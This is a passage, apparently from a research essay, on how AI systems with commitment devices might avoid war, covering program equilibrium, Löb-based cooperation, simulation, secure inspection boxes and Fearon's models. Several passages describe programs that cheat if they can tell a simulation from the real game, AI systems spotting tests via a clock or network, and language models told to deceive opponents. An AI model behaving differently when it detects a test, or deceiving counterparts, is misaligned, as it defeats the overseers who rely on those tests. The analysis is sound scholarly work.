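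When players have private information, the program must decide what to disclose as well as how to act, because a player cannot carry out the agreement until it knows the others' types. The program takes its agreed action if it finds that all the other players would disclose and take their agreed actions, and otherwise it punishes. It discloses to another player if that player would disclose in return and then keep the agreement, or join in the punishment if someone else broke it. With probability ε it discloses without checking, and with a similarly small probability it cooperates as soon as the others have disclosed.

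Each of these checks sets off several more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially with depth. If each simulation stopped at random independently of the others, the process might never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having all the simulations at one level use the same random number, so that they stop together. They also hide the level from the programs, because a program that could tell it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

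Occasional unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. The paper proves that no player can gain more than *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by switching to another program, where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. For small ε this is about 2ε*u*. In the example *u* is roughly 1, so the limit is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.23 when ε is 0.1. Each side expects to gain only 0.05 from the deal, so the larger limit would allow a player to gain more by cheating than from the deal itself.

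A smaller ε takes more computing. The proof relies on the simulations stopping once two successive levels both draw unconditional cooperation, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 0.01. The programs are certain to stop, but the computing they need grows exponentially with the number of levels, so nobody could run them as written. The programs also sometimes punish a player that would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers could replace the hard-coded decisions with learned ones, though how to do so is an open question.

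### Binding the inspector

The deal in the example works because country 1 commits itself before it learns anything. If country 1 could see country 2's secrets without being bound, it would gain 0.1 by attacking the weak point, leaving a strong country 2 with 0.45 instead of the promised 0.65. Country 2 would foresee this, refuse inspection and fight. Country 1 would also be tempted to go back on the shares if it saw that country 2 was weak, because it would rather give 0.2 than 0.25. In cases like this one, disclosure therefore solves the problem of private information only if the agents can already make binding commitments that last at least as long as the secret remains useful.

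Country 1 has to read country 2's program to see what country 2 has committed to, but the program may also contain the facts that country 2 wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention one solution, in which an agent keeps the code for its strategy separate from its private information and shows only the code.

Their other solution uses copies. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what the commitment devices prescribe and report only that to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Clifton describes the same idea, with copies that pass back only the information needed to reach a bargain. In the example, the copies would report that country 2 gets 0.65. Country 1 could infer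 from this that country 2 was strong, but it would not learn where to strike.

With the box, country 1 no longer needs to promise not to attack the weak point, but both sides have to trust the box's hardware and software. They do not need a mediator, because the box makes no decisions. Even deletion could leak information. The weak point is in one of two places, so country 1's copy could reveal which by provoking deletion if it was the first and behaving properly if it was the second. Country 2's copy could stop this by recognising the plan in the other copy's code and forcing deletion in both cases, but it would have to understand the code well.

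DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, and say that current AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and commitment ability it assumes. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations.

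### What arms inspectors see

Governments have faced the same difficulty when negotiating limits on weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that is tempted to arm in secret and a rival that wants to be sure it is not doing so. Inspections must be thorough enough that cheating would probably be caught, but they must not reveal so much that the rival would do better to use what it learned to attack or arm against the inspected state. If even the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating reveal too much to be safe, no agreement is possible.

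Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the agreement would start the same arms race it would have faced without one, and both sides would rather avoid the cost. They conclude that secret arming leads to war only when the inspecting side cannot commit not to exploit what it sees. Their model has no programs or devices, but inspection depends on commitment in the same way as in the weak-point example.

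Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office ran his personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials followed the standard disclosure argument and took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. They were wrong because Iraq was also protecting Saddam's security. A rival could make the same mistake about an AI system that will not show its weights.

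Coe and Vaynman go further and say that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is harder to accept because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, though Coe and Vaynman regard those attempts largely as a way to end the weapons programmes.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspection might show how far its stocks of war material had run down. British leaders also worried about what France would conclude, because France was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Disclosure to a rival can therefore also make a state's allies lose confidence in it.

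The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem in the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. In later talks they proposed a sensor for one missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The sensor served much the same purpose as the copies in the box, by showing the one fact the agreement depended on. But whether a missile is of a banned type is a much simpler question than how strong an AI system is.

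Better technology does not necessarily make the trade-off easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that inspections are riskier when a technology is built into many other military and civilian activities, since inspectors then see much that the agreement does not cover. This is likely to be a serious problem for AI, because the same model may write software, plan logistics and control weapons.

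### Strength that disclosure destroys

In the weak-point example, country 2 is as strong after an inspection as before. But some military capabilities work only while the other side does not know about them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) describe how states in peacetime choose between revealing such a capability to gain political advantage and concealing it so that it will still work in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), they discuss the American ability to track Soviet submarines, which deteriorated for years after a spy ring disclosed it.

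Suppose that country 2 is strong only because of a secret method of attack, and that its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 once country 1 knew the method and prepared for it. If country 2 revealed the method to prove its strength, country 1 would offer it 0.4. Country 2 would rather keep the secret and fight for an expected 0.6.

A promise not to attack would not help here, because country 1 can reduce country 2's advantage by improving its own defences. Before seeing the method, country 1 could instead commit to concede 0.65, which would settle the present dispute. But country 2 would then enter the next dispute with a 0.5 chance of winning, having gained only 0.05 from the deal. Using the method in a war would reveal it too, so the deal compares better with war than these numbers suggest. Country 2 has most to lose from disclosure when it could otherwise expect to keep the method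 secret for a long time without fighting.

Capabilities that lose their value once revealed could be a large part of an AI system's strength. If its advantage comes from flaws it has found in a rival's software, the direct way to prove the advantage is to show the flaws, which the rival could then repair. International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a podcast about Green and Long's article, notes that such repairs can be quick in cyber conflict. Copies of the systems in a secure box could examine the flaws and report only the chance of winning. An inspector that could prove it had erased what it saw could do the same. Without either, a system that depends on secret capabilities will look weaker to its rivals than it is, and they will make it offers that it would rather fight than accept.

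## Commitment problems and programs that read each other's code

Two sides that hide nothing from each other can still face a commitment problem, because each may know that the other would gain by breaking an agreement. In theory, programs that read each other's code can solve this problem, because one program's action can depend on the other's code.

### An agreement that nobody can enforce

Suppose A and B are equally strong and have agreed to split a stake worth 1 equally. Each can keep the agreement or break it. If both break it, they fight, and each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If only one breaks it, that side gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

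| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| A breaks | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 0.2 more by breaking the agreement, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and get 0.4 each, when they would have got 0.5 each by keeping it. This happens even though neither has misjudged the other's strength, costs or goals, and both can foresee the outcome.

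Reading each other's plans doesn't solve the commitment problem as long as each side remains free to change its own. A gains by breaking the agreement whether it sees that B plans to keep it or to break it, and the same is true for B. The only pair of plans that neither side would want to change is for both to break the agreement.

A binding promise to keep the agreement if and only if the other side does would change this. If B is bound by such a promise, A gets 0.5 by keeping the agreement and 0.4 by breaking it, so A keeps it. But two conditional promises may not determine a single outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If each promises to go if and only if the other goes, they can keep their promises either by both going or by both staying at home. If one promises to do the same as the other, and the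 other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives a similar example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each side's rule respond to the other side's rule rather than the resulting action. A newspaper that followed this principle would accept an advertisement only if it gave a definite price against every advertisement the competitor could place. Program games follow the same principle, because each program responds to the other's text.

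### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest solution uses the fact that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that compares the other player's text with its own, keeps the agreement if they are identical, and otherwise breaks it. If A and B both submit this program, both keep the agreement and get 0.5. If A submits anything else, B's program breaks the agreement and A gets at most 0.4, so A has no reason to switch. The program only compares text, which avoids the circular problem of each program having to predict what the other will do.

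The idea predates Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and to a 1998 book by Rubinstein. Tennenholtz went further and proved a general result for games with any number of players, using the same kind of punishment as DiGiovanni and Clifton's later proof. If one player's text differs from the agreed program, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Any combination of strategies that gives each player at least that payoff can therefore be an equilibrium.

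The program cooperates only with its exact copy, so it would break the agreement even with a side that was certain to keep it, if that side's program differed at all from its own. As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's first construction, a difference of a single blank space counts as a breach, so the two sides have to agree on the exact text first.

Two AI systems could check that their weights were identical even if nobody could predict what either would do, because comparing files doesn't require understanding what is in them. They would also have to compare their instructions and stored state, since the same weights can produce different behaviour with different instructions.

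### Cooperating when there is a proof

To cooperate with programs that differ from it, a program has to work out what they will do. One way is to look for a proof, an approach that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed using mathematical logic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced in 2022. The program searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system that proves only true statements, so the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

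When the program meets its own copy, both cooperate, provided the length limit is large enough. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues note that one might therefore expect an endless regress, in which neither search succeeds and both programs defect.

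Löb's theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because it means that even a reliable system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Here P is the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program's text shows that if P has a short enough proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, so P will be true. The condition in Löb's theorem therefore holds. The rest of the argument, leaving aside the limit on length, runs as follows:

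1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P is true".
2. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L has a proof, P has a proof too.
3. If P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. But this is what L says, so the argument so far is a proof of L.
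4. Since L has a proof, it follows from L that P is true. The whole argument is therefore a proof of P.

The search finds such a proof, so both copies cooperate. The pair is also a program equilibrium, since no other program could get more than 0.5 from an opponent it cannot exploit.

This program cooperates with many programs whose code is very different from its own, including one that cooperates with everybody. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes a stricter program, which additionally checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

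But "defect unless proof of cooperation" also defects against some opponents that cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues show that one such opponent is its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, and the same swap turns any proof that one could find into a proof that the other could find. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the first program would cooperate after proving that the second would cooperate, while the second defected. That is impossible when only true statements have proofs, so both searches fail. The second program then cooperates, but the first defects because there is no short enough proof of that cooperation.

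It may be hard to prove that a search will fail. To show that the mirror image cooperates, the first program would have to prove that another search as long as its own finds nothing. For some other pairs of programs, Duclaux and colleagues find that the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be. The searches are also far too long to run, so researchers work out the outcomes by reasoning about the programs. Nobody can currently prove results of this kind about a large neural network.

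### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can simulate its opponent instead of proving what it will do. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does in a simulation. The paper compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In a game played only once, the simulation takes the place of the previous round. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the program to private information.

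In the treaty example, keeping the agreement costs a side 0.2 whatever the other does, and the other's keeping it is worth 0.3. Suppose B submits Oesterheld's program and A submits a program that keeps the agreement with probability *q*. B's program then keeps it with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and A expects

0.4 − 0.2*q* + 0.3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*).

A's payoff rises with *q* as long as 0.3(1 − ε) is more than 0.2, so A does best to keep the agreement if ε is below 1/3. With ε at 0.01, A gets 0.403 by always breaking the agreement and 0.5 by always keeping it. With ε at 0.5, A would get 0.55 by always breaking it, which is more than the 0.5 from keeping it, so the arrangement would collapse. A smaller ε again takes more computing, but far less than when the players have private information. When two such programs meet, the chain is 1/ε programs long on average, or 100 when ε is 0.01.

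*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) emphasises that simulation-based programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike, even if their texts differ. Oesterheld's program, like the proof-based one, cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with everybody. Tennenholtz's program defects against Oesterheld's because their texts differ. Oesterheld's program correctly predicts this by simulation, so the two nearly always fight.

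As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction, the opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. A program in a program game cannot tell them apart because it receives the same input both times, but an AI system with access to a clock or a network might. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that a test deters cheating only if the tested system cannot distinguish it from the real situation.

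### What the folk theorem delivers

The three programs show that cooperation is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The folk theorem by Kalai and colleagues, on which Clifton's taxonomy relies, is much more general. It covers games between two players who know each other's payoffs, and its commitment devices can be programs, contracts or agents with fixed instructions. For any such game, there is a set of devices that makes every outcome an equilibrium as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. A player can always decline to commit and play the original game instead, in which case the other player's device cannot react to the action it chooses.

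In the treaty example, each side can guarantee itself 0.4 whatever the other does. Two of the resulting equilibria are an equal split, which gives each side 0.5, and a lottery that lets A break the agreement with probability 1/3 while B keeps it. Under the lottery, A gets about 0.57 on average and B gets 0.4, the same as from war.

The result covers more cases than Tennenholtz's because the devices can hold lotteries together. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. Without a lottery, no outcome gives both players more than they get when both fight. If each player's program randomised separately, the best equal payoff would be 3.125 on average, with each fighting with probability 5/8, because sometimes both would still fight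 or both would relinquish. With a single lottery to decide who relinquishes, each player gets 5 on average. The players can run this lottery themselves by each choosing heads or tails at random and basing the result on whether the choices match, so neither can influence it alone.

Perfect knowledge combined with commitment therefore always allows a peaceful outcome in these games, provided that peace is better for both sides than what each could secure alone. But as with DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, war is still an equilibrium. Suppose B submits a program that ignores what it reads and always breaks the agreement. A can then do no better than submit the same program, which gives both sides 0.4. Duclaux and colleagues state more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead.

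Kalai and colleagues' example also has both a good and a bad equilibrium. A divorcing couple are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer, who is aggressive towards everyone, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Neither gains by switching if both have hired flexible lawyers, or if both have hired tough ones. There is some reason to expect both to hire flexible lawyers, because in this example a flexible lawyer never does worse than a tough one and sometimes does better.

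That argument does not carry over to larger sets of programs. Suppose A and B can each submit either of two versions of Tennenholtz's program, which contain the same rule in different words. Each version is the best reply to itself, but no program is the best reply to both, so what A should submit depends on what it expects B to submit. Two agents that both want peace can therefore choose programs that fight each other. The problem is worse when they prefer different peaceful equilibria, as they would if each wanted the lottery that favours it.

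There is some evidence that cooperative programs do well when many programs compete. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more than average became more common. Mutual defection, which represents war, was still an equilibrium, but every population started from a random mixture ended up fully cooperative. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations did. But two rival powers may face each other only once, with no population in which bad strategies can die out first. The result also depends on which programs the researchers include.

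### Language models as players

Language models can already write and read simple strategic programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested both abilities. To test reading, the researchers showed each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public software library. The model had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers checked its answers by running the code.

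OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names from the code, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced all the names with meaningless strings. Models did much better when asked to reason step by step. On the original code, this raised the score of a smaller model, Mistral Small, from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

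The treaty example shows roughly how accurate a reader has to be. Suppose B's program judges correctly with probability *a* whether A will keep the agreement, and acts on that judgement. A then expects 0.2 + 0.3*a* from keeping the agreement and 0.4 + 0.3(1 − *a*) from breaking it. Keeping it is better only if *a* is above 5/6, or about 83%. The best models in the study were just above this level and many were below it. Newer models would probably do better, but the strategies in the test came from a library whose contributors were not trying to fool a reader, as a rival that wanted to break an agreement would be.

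Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played each other in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, that player gains one point and the other loses two. Each program received its opponent's code as an input. After each match, the models saw the opponent's program and wrote new ones for the next. Each pairing played a series of ten matches, which the researchers repeated ten times. They told some models only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

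The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others, but they did not earn much more. The cooperative models lost a moderate amount to the other two groups. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate which kind of model would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the models that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

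The programs seldom relied on reading code during play, and did so much less after the first match, although the models kept reacting to their opponents' earlier programs when they wrote new ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which depends on the opponent's past moves and not its code. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would use transparency to cooperate in a game that they play only once, where tit for tat is useless. In an earlier experiment by Hutter in 2020, reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other did not learn to cooperate, according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner.

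The models in this study also read only short programs. Each model could replace its program before the next match, and the code did not commit the model that had written it.

### Whether the code that was read is the code that acts

In a program game, the rules guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that acts for it. Real agents have to establish this for themselves. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each player can replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. They prove that, leaving aside players who randomise, the program game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, so war is the only equilibrium outcome in the treaty example.

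The program could change itself. If its text contains an instruction to drop the agreement next year, a careful reader will find it. Changes that depend on what the system learns later are harder to rule out, because the reader would have to know what the system will experience and how it will respond. A ten-year agreement is therefore much harder to verify than a single exchange.

A company or government that runs an AI system can also retrain it, give it new instructions or shut it down, and nothing in the system's code shows whether the owner will do so. Suppose B's program keeps the agreement after reading A's, and A's owner then replaces A's program with one that breaks it with probability *r*. B expects 0.5 − 0.3*r*, which is more than the 0.4 it would get from war as long as *r* is below 1/3. But A's owner gains 0.2 every time it makes the switch, so *r* will be close to 1 unless something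 prevents or punishes it. Owners who want other systems to believe their system's promises therefore have to make a binding commitment not to interfere with it.

Even if nobody changes a program, it may not be the only one acting for its side. Software is easy to copy, so A could show B a system that keeps the agreement while a second copy with different instructions controls A's weapons. Clifton's proposal that AGIs let rivals inspect copies of them has this problem, because inspecting a copy shows how that copy behaves but not what else A is running. B would need to know that no other system could act for A, which A cannot show by opening any one system to inspection.

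Hardware can help to establish which program is running. In remote attestation, a chip with a secret key from its manufacturer measures the software it loads and signs the result. B can check the signature and compare the measurement with the program it has read. This would catch an owner who replaced the program before loading it. It would not show what other machines were doing, and a measurement taken when the program started might not reflect later changes to its memory. B also has to trust the manufacturer and trust that A cannot tamper with a chip in A's own building. If A is a government, it may be able to pressure the manufacturer.

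Another approach is to put the commitment somewhere that neither side controls. A smart contract is a program that many computers on a network store and run, so no one party can secretly change it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that smart contracts could commit parties to transactions that depend on other parties' contracts. They compare this to countries passing climate bills that take effect only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

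In the treaty example, each side could deposit 0.25 in a contract that destroys the deposit of any side that breaks the agreement. A side that broke the agreement would then gain 0.2 but lose its deposit, so both sides would keep to it. But a contract can only act on what the network records, so someone would have to report honestly whether troops have crossed a border. Larger stakes also require larger deposits, and a state or AI system fighting for its survival may have nothing valuable enough to deposit.

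The third approach is to build a successor jointly, which Clifton calls a value handshake. Neither side has to take the other's word for what the successor's code is, because each can watch it being built, check every part of it, and see it start. If both then hand over everything they could fight with, it no longer matters whether either wants to break the agreement.

Giving the successor a weighted combination of the two sides' goals, say 60% A's and 40% B's, would not necessarily make it divide the stake. If each side values a share in proportion to its size, the successor would give A everything, because every part of the stake counts for more in A's hands. The two sides would then have to write the division itself, or a lottery, into the successor's goal. A weighted combination produces a division only if each additional share is worth less than the one before. For example, if each side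 valued a share at its square root, the same weights would give A about 69%.

The handover is the other weak point, because whichever side gives up its forces first is exposed until the other does the same. The two could hand over their forces in small steps, so that neither could gain much by stopping at any step. Once the successor was stronger than either side, it could enforce the remaining steps. But this secures the peace only if both sides have handed over everything. A hidden reserve, or a copy of the old system on an undeclared machine, could still attack the successor.

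## First strikes, shifting power and the cost of staying armed

The treaty example did not explain why each side gained by breaking the agreement. Fearon describes three situations that produce such a gain even when both sides know each other's strength, costs and goals: striking first gives an advantage, one side is growing stronger, or the disputed stake is itself a source of strength. Powell adds a fourth, in which the defences that keep the peace cost more than a war would. Inspection helps with some of these situations and can make others more dangerous.

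### Striking first

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Strategies such as tit for tat don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate.

The same problem can arise in the bargaining model. Suppose A wins with probability *pF* if it attacks first and *pS* if B does. A can get *pF* − *cA* by attacking, so it will keep to a division only if its share is at least that large. B can get 1 − *pS* − *cB* by attacking, so it will keep to a division only if A's share is no more than *pS* + *cB*. No division satisfies both when

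*pF* − *pS* > *cA* + *cB*,

which means that striking first instead of second improves a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of the war.

Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1 and A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once. If striking first adds 0.05 to a side's chance of winning, the stable divisions give A between 0.55 and 0.65, a range half as wide as it would be with no first-strike advantage. If striking first adds 0.15, A insists on at least 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.55, so no division is stable. Both would still prefer a division at 0.6 to a war that both start at once, which would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. But A could get 0.65 by attacking without warning, and B could get 0.45, so neither would keep to the division.

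Only an advantage in the chance of winning can eliminate the bargaining range. If a side just loses less by attacking than by defending, the range narrows but doesn't disappear, because both sides still lose something by fighting. Fearon adds that a technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely may even widen the range if states care most about surviving.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and the military advantage did not worry them until late in the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome. This historical argument is less reassuring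 about AI systems, which might face each other with weapons that nobody has lived with before. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centres within minutes could leave it unable to retaliate.

Inspection reduces a first-strike advantage that comes from surprise. If warning of an attack cut the advantage from 0.15 to 0.08, the divisions between 0.58 and 0.62 would become stable again without either side promising anything. But warning helps only a defender that can react in time, and an inspection that showed an attacker where to aim would increase the advantage. If each side could instead bind itself not to attack as long as the other was similarly bound, the size of the advantage would no longer matter.

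### Fear of a worse peace later

A side may also be tempted to attack because its rival is growing stronger. Suppose A and B contest a stake worth 1 in each of two periods and value both periods equally. A war in the first period decides who gets the stake in both. A would win that war with probability 0.8, but if it waited until the second period, its probability of winning would be only 0.2. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

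If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. If A waits, B expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting in the second period and will not accept less. That leaves A with at most 0.3 in the second period. Even if B gives up the whole stake in the first period, A gets at most 1.3 in total, so it attacks.

Both sides would do better if B could bind itself now. If B gave A the whole stake in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second, A would get 1.6 and B 0.4. Without a binding promise, B will want to take back part of A's share once B is strong enough, and A knows this. More information would not help, because neither side is mistaken about anything.

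Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. In the example, A and B would reach a settlement in the second period without fighting. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

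Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone.

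A rising side can sometimes avoid the attack by limiting its own growth. If B grew less, so that A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could get up to 1.6 by waiting, and B would keep at least 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it expects from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

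### Powell's general condition

Powell shows that the same mechanism operates in all three of Fearon's situations. Each side has a fallback, the payoff it could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's fallback grows from one period to the next by more than the amount peace would save, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus. In the example, there is 2 to divide, and the fallbacks are now 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the surplus is 0.2. If A waits, B's fallback rises by 0.4 to 0.7, so bargaining breaks down. In the general version, payoffs in the next period count for somewhat less than payoffs now.

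The condition works because a side cannot credibly promise to accept less than its fallback. B will be able to secure 0.7 later, so it can credibly offer A at most the remaining 1.3. Whether A attacks therefore depends on both the size and the speed of the shift. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B's fallback would rise by 0.1 and the two could settle. With these costs, A attacks only if its chance will fall below 0.4. Powell finds the same pattern in models of coups and civil wars, where one group is temporarily strong and cannot trust its rivals' promises.

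A large enough first-strike advantage satisfies the condition, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. This shifts power toward the rival even though neither side has gained any weapons.

The condition also covers disputes over things that make their owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to demand more. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's, which shows that concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. If each one changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side gives up one piece after another and nobody fights. War requires a concession that changes the balance abruptly, such as surrendering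 a mountain pass. Powell finds that how large the jump must be depends on who is dissatisfied and who makes the offers. In one version of his model, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the balance of power has to jump by at least 0.25.

AI systems might bargain over both computing hardware and the weights of powerful systems. They could hand over hardware a few machines at a time, but a copy of the weights gives the recipient the whole system at once, and the sender cannot take it back.

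### Build-ups that a rival can see

In the example so far, A's decline happens without anyone choosing it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come instead from a state's decision to arm. They find that visibility is much more valuable in such cases.

Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.8 unless B spends 0.1 on weapons, which would be ready in the second period and cut A's chance to 0.2. If A can see B start building them, A will attack before they are ready, because it would rather fight than face an armed B. B would then have spent 0.1 for nothing, so it does not start. The threat of attack keeps the peace without a binding commitment from either side, however large the shift in power would be.

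If A might miss the build-up, B is tempted to arm in secret and present A with the result. A knows this, so it may attack without evidence of a build-up. The table applies the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix to these numbers. In their two-period model, a war decides who gets the stake for only one period, but it also stops the weapons programme.

| Chance that A detects a build-up | Chance of war | Share of wars in which B had not armed |
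|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 75% | 67% | 17% |
| 84% or more | 0% | none |

At lower levels of detection, B sometimes arms and A sometimes attacks without evidence. Once A would catch more than five build-ups in six, arming is no longer worth 0.1 to B and the danger of war disappears. Debs and Monteiro prove more generally that better detection makes preventive wars rarer and makes fewer of them mistaken. With these numbers, though, most of the benefit comes near the five-in-six threshold. Inspections that catch three build-ups in four prevent many mistaken attacks but still leave war more likely than not.

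This result seems to contradict the earlier offer game, in which country 2 armed openly when country 1 could see everything, but the timing differs. In the offer game, country 1 could not act until the weapons were finished, whereas Debs and Monteiro assume that weapons take time to build and that the rival can attack in the meantime. Visibility therefore deters a build-up only if the rival can respond before it is complete. The rival must also gain from responding. If a war cost A and B more than 0.6 between them, A would not attack, and B would arm openly.

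Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq in their blog article *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013). Inspections in Iraq had produced ambiguous results, the United States expected to lose little in a war, and after the September 2001 attacks its leaders had less faith that their intelligence services would detect a threat in time. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but it could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons, and the United States did not attack it.

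Other political scientists dispute this account. According to Debs and Monteiro, David Lake attributes the war to cognitive biases and self-delusion on both sides. Spaniel argues that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. The war is therefore weak evidence for the theory, but the theory's prediction about a perfectly visible build-up does not depend on this case.

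### Shifts that nobody chose

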